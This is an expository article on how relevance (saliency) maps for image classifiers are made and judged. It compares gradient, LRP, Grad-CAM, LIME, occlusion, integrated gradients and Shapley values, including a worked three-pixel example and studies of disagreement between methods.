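# What makes a good relevance map for an image classifier: formal definitions and human judgement

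## Relevance maps and the question of what makes one good

A relevance map shows which parts of an image mattered for an image classifier's answer. An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a class, such as "horse" or "car". Researchers usually print the map as a colour overlay on the image, so it is also called a heatmap or saliency map. People want these maps mostly for neural networks, which compute their answers through many layers of simple units. The connections between the units have weights, often millions of them, which a training procedure has adjusted using example images. Anyone with access to the network can list the weights, but cannot tell from the list why the network classified a particular image as a horse.

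Mathematically, the classifier is a function f. It takes a picture x, which is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and returns a number f(x), the classifier score, which expresses how strongly the picture counts as a member of some class. *Can We Open the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks?* (Kutyniok, 2021) gives the example of a monkey detector that scores a photograph of a monkey 0.97 and a picture of something else 0.07. A classifier with a thousand classes has a thousand such functions, and a map explains one of them at a time. The map assigns a number, or a plain yes or no, to each pixel or patch of x. This requirement is very weak, since a list of random numbers or a copy of the picture would meet it. Whether a map is good depends on what "mattered" means and how anyone could check it.

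### Five common ways to make a map

The simplest method uses the gradient, the list of derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight measures the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given picture, and the derivatives are the weights of that function. One backward pass through the network computes them all. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changed the backward pass to get guided backpropagation. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative, and the ordinary gradient does not pass back through a unit in that state. Guided backpropagation also discards every negative signal on the way back, so its result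 is no longer a true gradient.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presents a method that starts with the score f(x) and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, typically in proportion to what each unit contributed to the next layer. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel values add up to f(x). *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that goes back only as far as the last layer with a spatial layout, whose output is a stack of small grids, 14 by 14 cells in the networks of the time. The method multiplies each grid by the average gradient of the score with respect to its cells, adds the grids up and keeps only the positive values, which gives a coarse blob over the picture.

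LIME needs no access to the network's internals. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divided the picture into patches of similar pixels, greyed out random selections of them and recorded the classifier's score each time. They then fitted a linear model with only a few terms to these scores, giving more weight to versions closer to the original picture. The model's coefficients are the map. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that this form of explanation is limited, since no selection of patches can express why a classifier calls sepia-toned photographs "retro".

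These five recipes do not all estimate the same quantity. Kutyniok remarked that the squared derivative, a close relative of the gradient map, shows which pixels would make the picture look more or less like a cat if they changed. This is different from showing which pixels make it a cat.

### Judging maps by eye

The inventors of these methods argued for them largely with pictures. Simonyan and colleagues printed maps for randomly selected test images and wrote that one can expect the strongly marked pixels to lie where the object is. Springenberg and colleagues preferred guided backpropagation because its visualisations were cleaner and sharper than those of an older method. Bach and colleagues intended their heatmaps to let a human expert verify the classifier's decision "intuitively". Ribeiro and colleagues showed the patches behind a well-known network's top three answers for one photograph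 and called what the network had picked up "quite natural to humans". In each case, the picture satisfies the reader because the map marks roughly what a person would have marked.

Researchers also offered evidence besides pictures. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects and entered a localisation contest. They missed the object in 46.4% of cases, against 29.9% for the winning system, which was trained for the task. Selvaraju and colleagues asked what makes a good visual explanation and answered that it should pick out the target class and show fine detail. In a localisation test with a single guess per picture, their method, Grad-CAM, had an error of 56.5%, against 61.1% for the gradient map on the same network. They also ran experiments with people, as Ribeiro and colleagues did.

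A box test relies on intuition more than it appears to. The box records where a person sees the object, but a classifier may be using something else. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a classifier that recognised boats by the water around them and trains by the rails. A perfectly accurate map of that classifier would mark the water and rails, so it would do badly on the box test.

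Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) argued in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* that researchers had mostly judged maps by comparing them with human intuition about which features are important, and that nobody had formally defined what it means for an input feature to be relevant to a decision. They named two exceptions. Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a payoff among players, are justified by game-theoretic arguments and not by how the map looks. Pixel-flipping compares methods numerically by altering pixels in the order in which the map ranks them and recording how the score changes.

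The first part of the complaint is fair as long as it keeps the word "mostly", since earlier work included contests and user experiments. The second part is more fundamental, because contests and user experiments measure how well a map agrees with something, or how useful it is, without defining the quantity it should report. Macdonald and colleagues defined a set of pixels as relevant if the classifier's score stays nearly constant when the remaining pixels take random values.

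Kutyniok, who co-wrote that paper, later framed the programme as three questions: what relevance is in a mathematical sense, what a good relevance map is, and how to compare different maps. (A fourth concerned other kinds of data.) She proposed to answer the first with information theory, the second by treating the search for a map as an optimisation problem, and the third with a common framework for comparison. The order makes sense, because ranking two maps requires first deciding what they should show. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (Kutyniok, 2022), a survey for the International Congress of Mathematicians, still called explainability "a wide open field" from the standpoint of mathematical foundations.

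There are now many measures of explanation quality, but the field lacks agreement on them. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications that propose a way to score explanations automatically, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Few of the measures come with a threshold for a good explanation, and according to Dembinsky and colleagues, many studies still present a handful of examples and trust readers to recognize a good one.

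### Faithful, plausible, minimal, stable

Much of the confusion comes from using "good" for several properties. Faithfulness is agreement between the map and what the classifier computes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, requires the map to identify all regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Plausibility is agreement between the map and what a person expects to see marked. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which deals with language rather than images, insists on separating the two because an explanation can have either property without the other. It adds that a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

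Minimality means that a map marks no more of the picture than it needs to. If a map marks the whole picture, the marked pixels suffice for the classifier's answer, but the map is uninformative. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) gives the strict definition from logic, in which a set of features is minimal if their values guarantee the answer and removing any feature would lose that guarantee. Stability means that the map changes little when the picture or the trained network changes in ways that should not matter. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a map that marks the centre of every picture is perfectly stable.

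Improving one property can also worsen another. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to fool it, made maps sparser and more stable under random noise in the picture, but could reduce another form of stability.

The best-known example of a relevance map that looks wrong but is faithful to its classifier comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The paper compared a deep network with an older classifier built on Fisher vectors, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy. Layer-wise relevance propagation marked the horse and its rider for the deep network, but for the older classifier it marked the lower left corner of the picture, which contained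 only a line of text naming the photograph's source.

The second map correctly shows that the older classifier relied on the source tag, although it looks like a failure to someone judging by eye. Lapuschkin and colleagues found such a tag on about one fifth of the horse pictures and hardly anywhere else. The organisers had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright mark. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out, the older classifier's score for "horse" dropped markedly, while the deep network's score barely moved. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Researchers call such a classifier a Clever Hans, after a horse that audiences around 1900 believed could count. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever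 Hans* (2026) describes a similar case in a classifier of smiling faces, where a watermark also stands out in the heatmaps.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) show the opposite case, a plausible map that is false, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down until nothing the network had learned remained. The guided backpropagation map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, stayed practically the same throughout. It also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a classifier. In another experiment, they trained a network on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, so that it could learn nothing general about digits, and guided backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a zero. In both experiments, guided backpropagation highlighted what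 a person would expect, regardless of what the network had learned. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change under the same treatment.

Together, the two cases show why looking harder at a heatmap does not help. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a bird. If the heatmap covers the bird, either the classifier and the map are both sound, or both have failed in ways that happen to look fine. If it covers the background, one of them is at fault, but the viewer cannot tell which. Researchers settled both cases by experimenting on the classifier, cutting out a tag for the horses and scrambling the weights for the junco.

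### Two questions inside "without human intuition"

Trying to free relevance maps from human intuition raises two separate questions. The first is whether a map can be scored without anyone looking at it. The second is whether relevance can be defined without any human choice.

Pixel-flipping makes it partly possible to score relevance maps without human judgement. A program can remove pixels, record the classifier's scores and rank large numbers of maps without relying on anyone's idea of what the pictured object looks like. People still choose how the test works, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists choices that can affect the results of such tests: how large a piece to remove at a time, what to replace it with, and whether to track the score of the class the classifier chose or of the correct one.

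The same holds for the methods that produce the maps. Simonyan and colleagues computed three derivatives for each pixel, one per colour channel, and kept the largest in absolute value. Summing them would have given a different map. Bach and colleagues defined layer-wise relevance propagation as a set of constraints and acknowledged that different procedures, with different results, may satisfy them.

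Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that there is no single notion of relevance. They ask what would make a feature irrelevant, and get different answers depending on whether one is interested in the fitted function, statistical association, predictive accuracy or cause and effect. For example, the source tag on the horse pictures is statistically relevant because it occurs together with the label "horse" in the collection. It is relevant to the function that the older classifier computes, but almost irrelevant to the one that the deep network computes. It is causally irrelevant to whether the picture shows a horse, since pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari does not make it a picture of a horse.

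All of these verdicts are correct, and no calculation determines which one a map should show. Raskutti and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should not benchmark two methods against each other unless they know that both target the same notion of relevance.

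## Deciding what relevance means: five definitions on a three-pixel classifier

Most people who ask for a relevance map want to know about the function the classifier computes, not statistical patterns in a photo collection or causes in the world. Even when the question is only about that function, "relevant" has at least five meanings. A pixel may be relevant because small changes to it change the score, because removing it changes the score, because it accounts for a share of the score, because it helps guarantee the answer, or because changing it could change the answer.

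These meanings already come apart on a classifier with three pixels, which comes from *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023):

f(x) = x1·x2 + (1 − x1)·x3

Each pixel is either black (0) or white (1). Pixel 1 works as a switch. When it is white, the score equals pixel 2, and when it is black, the score equals pixel 3. Of the eight possible images, (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) score 1, and the other four score 0. Because the score is always 0 or 1, it is also the predicted class.

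The image to explain is (1, 0, 1). The switch is white, so the classifier reads pixel 2. That pixel is black, so f = 0. Huang and Marques-Silva wrote the classifier as a logical formula. The polynomial gives the same eight scores and also scores images with grey pixels, which the gradient-based definitions need.

### Local sensitivity

The gradient map assigns to each pixel the derivative ∂f/∂xi. It answers the question of how fast the score would rise if the pixel became slightly brighter. For this classifier the derivatives are

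- ∂f/∂x1 = x2 − x3 = 0 − 1 = −1
- ∂f/∂x2 = x1 = 1
- ∂f/∂x3 = 1 − x1 = 0

so the map is (−1, 1, 0). Someone who knew only that these numbers show "relevance" would probably take pixel 2 as evidence for class 1, because its number is positive. In fact pixel 2 is black, and that is why the score is 0. The derivative describes what a change in the pixel would do, and pixel 2 has not changed.

The gradient also depends on the classifier's scores for inputs other than black-and-white images. Replacing x1 with its square in the formula leaves all eight scores unchanged, since 0 and 1 are their own squares, but the derivative for pixel 1 becomes −2. Two classifiers that agree on every black-and-white image can therefore have different gradient maps.

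### Effect of removal

Occlusion compares the score of the image with its score after something else has taken the pixel's place:

relevance of pixel i = f(x) − f(x with pixel i replaced)

On real images, researchers usually cover one patch at a time. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues slid a 10-by-10-pixel window across each image and used the drop in the classifier's confidence as the relevance of the covered pixels.

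With black as the replacement, removing pixel 1 turns the image into (0, 0, 1), which scores 1, so pixel 1 gets 0 − 1 = −1. Pixel 2 is already black, so replacing it changes nothing. Removing pixel 3 gives (1, 0, 0), which still scores 0. The map is (−1, 0, 0). With white as the replacement, pixels 1 and 3 don't change, but turning pixel 2 white raises the score to 1, so the map is (0, −1, 0).

A negative number here means the pixel's present value keeps the score down, and so supports the answer 0. A reader of the black version would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses only pixel 1, and a reader of the white version that it uses only pixel 2. A pixel that already has the replacement colour automatically gets a zero, however much the classifier depends on it. Choosing black or white at random with equal chance would give the average of the two maps, (−1/2, −1/2, 0).

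### Share of the score

Occlusion removes pixels one at a time, and the resulting relevance values need not sum to any particular total. The values in an additive attribution sum to the difference between the image's score and a reference score. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are the best-known additive attributions, and each is based on a set of axioms.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image b and moves in a straight line to the image x. Along the way it accumulates each pixel's derivative, multiplied by the distance the pixel travels:

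IGi = (xi − bi) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi (b + α(x − b)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

From a black baseline, the images along the line are (α, 0, α). The three derivatives there are −α, α and 1 − α, which average to −1/2, 1/2 and 1/2 over the line. Multiplying each average by the change in its pixel (1, 0 and 1) gives the map (−1/2, 0, 1/2). Its values sum to 0 because the black image and the image (1, 0, 1) both score 0.

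With a white baseline, only pixel 2 changes. The images along the line are (1, 1 − α, 1), the derivative for pixel 2 is 1 throughout, and the pixel's value changes by −1. The map is therefore (0, −1, 0). Its sum, −1, equals the change in score from 1 for the white image to 0 for the input.

The map from black is the most misleading if it is labelled only "relevance". A reader would conclude that pixel 3 raised the score and that pixel 2 played no part, when for this image the classifier reads pixel 2 and ignores pixel 3. Pixel 3's value of 1/2 comes from the grey images along the line. The score rises from 0 to 1/4 at the halfway point, (1/2, 0, 1/2), where the switch is half open, and then falls back to 0. Over the whole line, pixel 3 raises the score and pixel 1 lowers it by the same total amount.

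The Shapley value needs no grey images. It considers the pixels as if someone revealed them one by one, in every possible order, and averages how much each pixel changes the expected score when its turn comes. The expected score v(S) is the average of f when the pixels in the set S keep their values and the others are black or white with equal chance. The formula is

Shapley value of pixel i = sum over all sets S without i of |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

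where |S| is the number of pixels in S, and d, the number of pixels in the image, is 3. The weights are then 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single pixel and 1/3 for the pair. The values of v come from counting images:

| Pixels kept at their values | Expected score v(S) | Chance that the answer stays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
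| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| all | 0 | 1 |

Putting these into the formula gives

- pixel 1: 1/3·(1/2 − 1/2) + 1/6·(0 − 1/4) + 1/6·(1/2 − 3/4) + 1/3·(0 − 1/2) = −1/4
- pixel 2: 1/3·(1/4 − 1/2) + 1/6·(0 − 1/2) + 1/6·(1/2 − 3/4) + 1/3·(0 − 1/2) = −3/8
- pixel 3: 1/3·(3/4 − 1/2) + 1/6·(1/2 − 1/2) + 1/6·(1/2 − 1/4) + 1/3·(0 − 0) = 1/8

The sum is −1/2, which is the image's score (0) minus the average score of all eight images (1/2). Pixel 3 gets 1/8 because learning that it is white raises the expected score as long as the position of the switch is unknown. Once pixel 1 is known, pixel 3 adds nothing, so the 1/8 does not mean that pixel 3 contributed to this particular answer.

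### Sufficiency

A set of pixels is sufficient if their values alone determine the classifier's answer, whatever values the other pixels take. Formally, S is sufficient if f(z) = f(x) for every image z that agrees with x on S. As before, S is minimal if removing any pixel from it would make it insufficient.

All scores are 0 or 1, so an average of 0 in the table above means that every image in the group scores 0. This happens only when pixels 1 and 2 stay fixed, whether or not pixel 3 does too. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {1, 2}, which corresponds to the rule that if pixel 1 is white and pixel 2 is black, the score is 0.

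Instead of requiring a guarantee, one can look for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 3/4. Holding no pixels fixed keeps the answer with probability only 1/2. Holding pixel 2 gives exactly 3/4, and holding either of the others alone gives less, so the smallest set is {2}. This set leaves out the switch, and pixel 2 alone does not determine the score: in the image (0, 0, 1), pixel 2 is black but the score is 1.

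Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. Pixel 3 is irrelevant in this sense, yet its Shapley value is 1/8. They also found a relevant pixel with a Shapley value of 0. The image (1, 1, 1) scores 1 and has minimal sufficient sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so all three pixels are relevant. Revealing pixel 1 raises the expected score by 1/4 if only pixel 2 is known and lowers it by 1/4 if only pixel 3 is known, and these effects cancel to give pixel 1 a Shapley value of 0. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that Shapley values are inadequate for explaining classifiers.

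That conclusion depends on the definition of relevance they start from. The Shapley value is a correct answer to a question about expected scores, not about sufficiency. But their complaint does apply to how people describe Shapley values. They quote an earlier work's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. This is guaranteed only for a pixel that never changes the expected score, whichever other pixels are known. Pixel 3 sometimes does change it, but a reader would naturally take the claim to cover pixel 3, because it has no influence on the score of (1, 0, 1).

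### Power to change the answer

The last definition is based on pixels that could change the answer if their values were different. A set T can do this if some image z agrees with x everywhere outside T and f(z) ≠ f(x). Again, the interesting sets are the minimal ones, which researchers call contrastive explanations.

Changing pixel 1 alone gives (0, 0, 1), and changing pixel 2 alone gives (1, 1, 1). Either change flips the score from 0 to 1. Changing pixel 3 alone gives (1, 0, 0), which still scores 0.

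Here the answer-changing pixels are the same ones that make up the minimal sufficient set, but this isn't true of every image. On (1, 1, 1), {1, 2} is again sufficient, yet changing pixel 1 alone leaves the score at 1. The minimal answer-changing sets there are {2} and {1, 3}. On any image, every sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every answer-changing set. If they had no pixel in common, one could change the answer while holding the sufficient set fixed, which contradicts the definition of sufficiency.

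Pixel 3 also affects how the answer could change. Pixel 1 can flip the answer only because pixel 3 is white. If pixel 3 were black, changing pixel 1 would make the classifier read another black pixel, and the score would stay 0.

### Why all the maps are correct

| Question | Result at (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|
| How fast does the score rise as the pixel brightens? | (−1, 1, 0) |
| How does the score compare with the score after blackening the pixel? | (−1, 0, 0) |
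| How does it compare with the score after whitening the pixel? | (0, −1, 0) |
| What is the pixel's share of the change from a black image (integrated gradients)? | (−1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| What is its share of the change from a white image (integrated gradients)? | (0, −1, 0) |
| What is its share of the change from the average score (Shapley value)? | (−1/4, −3/8, 1/8) |
| Which minimal set of pixels guarantees the answer? | {1, 2} |
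| Which smallest set keeps the answer with probability 3/4? | {2} |
| Which single pixels can flip the answer? | 1 and 2 |

These results are all exact, and anyone can check them against the formula and the eight scores. Each additive map also adds up to the difference it divides among the pixels. The results disagree only because they use different definitions of relevance.

Pixel 2 shows this most clearly. The gradient gives it +1, and occlusion with white gives it −1, though both values reflect that turning pixel 2 white would raise the score from 0 to 1. The gradient is positive because the score would rise, and occlusion is negative because it subtracts the higher score from the present one. The two maps that use black for comparison give pixel 2 a zero because it is already black.

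Agreement between methods can be just as misleading. Occlusion with white and integrated gradients from white produce the same map, but this is not independent evidence that only pixel 2 matters. The image differs from an all-white one only in pixel 2, so both methods give every other pixel a zero regardless of the classifier.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. They want researchers to report what a method counts as the absence of a feature, what it compares the image with and along which path. The three-pixel classifier supports their view. But a method can still miscalculate the quantity it sets out to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP, a popular tool for estimating Shapley values, with exact values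 on 3,200 cases from six small sets of yes-or-no data. SHAP ranked all the features correctly in only 113 cases.

### Disagreement between methods on real images

Real classifiers take thousands of pixels as input and have no formula short enough to check by hand, so users can see that the maps conflict but not why. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, 21 had often seen the methods disagree, and 24 considered the raw numbers from different methods incomparable. They counted it as disagreement when the methods picked different top features, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs.

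Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between methods on 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, using ResNet-18, a standard image network. They ranked all pixels by relevance and compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Other pairs of gradient-based methods also disagreed strongly. LIME and KernelSHAP, which rate whole segments of the image, had a correlation of 0.90.

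Krishna and colleagues suggest that the level of detail may explain the contrast. This is plausible, since two methods can agree on a region and still order its pixels differently. However, the comparison changes the methods as well as the level of detail. KernelSHAP works much like LIME, so one would expect them to agree better than integrated gradients and SmoothGrad do.

Results outside photography also suggest that agreement follows the definition. Krishna and colleagues trained a neural network on records of criminal defendants, with seven features each. There the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but every pairing across these two groups disagreed strongly. The first two methods measure sensitivity, while the other two also take into account how far the input is from zero. (On the three-pixel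 image, multiplying the gradient by the input gives (−1, 0, 0), the same as occlusion with black.)

*Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports the same split for a brain-scan model. Integrated gradients had correlations of about 0.96 or higher with gradient times input, but a correlation of −0.35 with the plain gradient in one configuration. The paper rightly adds that the high correlations show that two related methods are consistent with each other but do not establish that either is faithful.

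Studies from 2026 in quite different fields have found disagreement between explanation methods for image models. *A comparative analysis of explainable AI (XAI) techniques* (Chakraborty, Dipto and colleagues, 2026) applied four methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and LIME, to classifiers of pet photographs. The methods tended to mark sensible features such as faces, eyes and outlines, but there was "only marginal consensus" on which features were critical.

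In *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study of blood smears, the regions marked by Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP overlapped by 0.58 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. For one parasite, Grad-CAM marked a staining artefact at the edge of the picture, LIME marked the parasite's body, and SHAP gave a diffuse map. As with the source tag on the horse pictures, only an experiment on the detector could show whether the detector relied on the artefact.

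Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu (2026), in *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis*, show five visibly different maps for each of two mineral grains that a network had classified correctly. The maps differ partly because three of the procedures explain the score of a particular class, while the other two trace the network's attention regardless of class. Two grains can only illustrate the problem, but Wood and colleagues also tested each procedure's ranking of regions on 30 other grains by deleting regions in order of relevance, and could not distinguish any of the rankings from a random order.

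A single method can produce conflicting maps when its settings change. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, applied occlusion to a network that finds flooded areas in radar images. They varied the size and shape of the removed patches and what replaced them, and obtained ambiguous and sometimes contradictory maps. This is the conflict between (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0) on a larger scale. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also notes that a relevant feature can become irrelevant when the baseline changes.

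Practitioners have no agreed way to deal with such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations for the defendant data and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know.

An obvious compromise is to combine the maps. *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ten methods on ImageNet and three medical collections. Each map is scored by masking the 20 patches it ranks highest and measuring how well the classifier still performs, so lower scores are better. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the best single method scored 0.34, and the plain average of all ten did worse, at 0.37. Selecting a suitable subset of the maps and then combining their rankings by voting rules lowered the score to between 0.30 and 0.32.

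The voting rules assume that each map is a noisy copy of one true ranking, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether such a ranking exists. Their gains show that combining maps can help with a removal test, one of the five questions. When maps are made to answer different questions, averaging them can destroy information that each contained. The average of the gradient map (−1, 1, 0) and the white occlusion map (0, −1, 0) is (−1/2, 0, 0), which gives no relevance to pixel 2, the pixel the classifier reads.

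## Choosing the output, the image parts and the replacement for removed pixels

A definition of relevance doesn't fully determine a map's values, because several settings still have to be chosen. Covert (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, treats a large group of methods as ways of simulating the removal of features. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they summarise the feature's influence. Occlusion and the Shapley value gave different results on the three-pixel classifier because they summarise influence differently. The other two choices have to be made separately, and for images someone must also decide what counts as a feature. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), a shorter account of the same framework, covers 26 existing methods and notes that their ways of removing features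 are interchangeable, so choosing LIME or Shapley values doesn't determine what replaces a removed pixel.

### Raw score, probability or contrast

The last layer of a network usually gives each class a raw score z, also called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function converts the raw scores of all C classes into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

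Either z_c or p_c can serve as the classifier score f(x), and the two can give quite different maps.

Adding the same number to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) added a number that depended strongly on one corner of the network's final pooling layer. This strongly distorted Grad-CAM maps of the raw score, which should have located a soccer ball, but did not change maps of the probability. The distorted maps were correct for the raw score, which now depended on the corner, but that dependence had no effect on which class scored highest.

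An invented classifier with two classes, husky and shih-tzu, shows what the difference means. Let "fur" and "eyes" be 1 if the picture shows thick fur or blue eyes, and 0 otherwise:

- z_husky = 2·fur + eyes
- z_shih-tzu = 2·fur

The gradient of the husky's raw score is 2 for fur and 1 for eyes. The probability of "husky" depends only on the difference between the raw scores, which equals "eyes", so its gradient for fur is 0. The raw score's gradient therefore shows which features support "husky", whereas the probability's gradient shows only those that favour "husky" over "shih-tzu".

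*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the general version for Grad-CAM, before the step that discards negative values:

map of p_c = p_c · sum over all other classes k of p_k · (map of z_c − map of z_k)

Each rival class counts in proportion to its probability. If a network gives probabilities of 0.90 to husky, 0.09 to shih-tzu and 0.01 to tabby cat, the comparison with shih-tzu has nine times the weight of the comparison with tabby cat. When one class has a probability close to 1, all its rivals have probabilities close to 0 and the whole map fades.

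Partly for this reason, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) recommends probabilities in general but suggests that Grad-CAM may do better with raw scores. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports the reverse, with Grad-CAM-type methods doing better with probabilities and methods that integrate gradients doing better with raw scores. Even if the two papers agreed, users would have to choose which of the two questions to ask based on their purpose, not on test results.

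With probabilities, the comparison classes are whichever ones the network finds likely, but the user may have a particular alternative in mind. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort such questions along two axes. The reference frame says whether the question names an alternative, and the granularity says whether it concerns a single class or a group of classes. Each question then has its own output, which an ordinary method can explain in place of the single-class score:

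| Question | Output to explain |
|---|---|
| Why sports car? | score of sports car |
| Why sports car and not convertible? | score of sports car − score of convertible |
| Why sports car and not another car? | score of sports car − sum of the other cars' scores |
| Why car? | sum of all cars' scores |
| Why car and not truck? | sum of all cars' scores − sum of all trucks' scores |

The third formula subtracts the sum of the other classes' scores, so it can count a feature that all classes in the group share as evidence against the chosen class. In one example from Elisha and colleagues, the group "car" has ten classes, nine besides "sports car". If a visible wheel raises the raw score of every car class by 1, its contribution is 1 − 9 = −8, and the map marks the wheel as strong evidence against "sports car". Subtracting the average instead would give 0, which seems more sensible for a shared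 feature. Elisha and colleagues use the average in their test for this question, but not in the formula for the map.

They devised four tests, one for each question except the plain "why sports car?". Each test blacks out the highest-ranked 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and records how the probabilities of the classes in question change. They ran five methods on two convolutional networks and five on two transformers, adapting methods to each question where necessary. Iterated integrated attributions, the only method run on both types, accumulates gradients over several layers. It came first in every test on every network and all three photo collections. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, it scored 25.07 for the contrast between two classes, against 22.64 for Grad-CAM and 13.48 for integrated gradients. For "why car?" questions, the scores were 46.17, 42.58 and 27.64 respectively.

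The methods ranked in nearly the same order for every question. The tests therefore support adapting existing methods to new questions, but give little reason to pick a different method for each. Three of the four researchers had also co-invented the winning method. It came only third on an older contrastive test, which Elisha and colleagues took as a sign that the older test was flawed, because the result did not fit the method's "focused and contrastive visual behavior". Their argument relies on judging maps by eye, which such tests are meant to replace.

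### Pixels, patches or wavelets

The husky example used fur and eyes as its parts, but a classifier receives pixels. A map can rate single pixels, square patches, or superpixels, the irregular patches that LIME uses. Large parts are easy to read but cannot separate a relevant detail from whatever lies next to it. Single pixels cause a different problem for methods that search for a mask, meaning a choice of what to keep and what to replace. Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* that an unrestricted mask can create artificial edges, which can form patterns that trigger the class but aren't in the original image. Researchers usually prevent this by forcing the mask to be smooth, but smooth masks form blobs that also cover irrelevant detail.

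The parts can also be combinations of pixel values instead of regions. For example, an image with two pixels, x1 and x2, can be written as their average, a = (x1 + x2)/2, and half their difference, b = (x1 − x2)/2. This loses no information, because x1 = a + b and x2 = a − b. If the parts are pixels, a classifier with the score x1 has a shorter explanation than one with the score x1 − x2, because it uses one pixel instead of two. If the parts are a and b, the second classifier has the shorter explanation, because its score is 2b, while the first classifier's score is a + b.

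Wavelets extend this to full-size images. Each wavelet coefficient records a change in brightness at one place, at one scale and in one direction, and a few coarse coefficients record the overall brightness. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes CartoonX, a method that applies Macdonald and colleagues' definition of relevance to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels.

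CartoonX gives each coefficient a mask value between 0 and 1, starting at 1. At every step it replaces the masked-out share of the coefficients with random noise, rebuilds the image and measures how far the classifier's output has moved. It then adjusts the mask to reduce

average change in the output + λ · (sum of the mask values)

where λ is the price of keeping a coefficient. Kolek and colleagues used 64 noise samples per step and 2,000 steps. Finally, the method applies the mask to a grey version of the photograph and prints the result.

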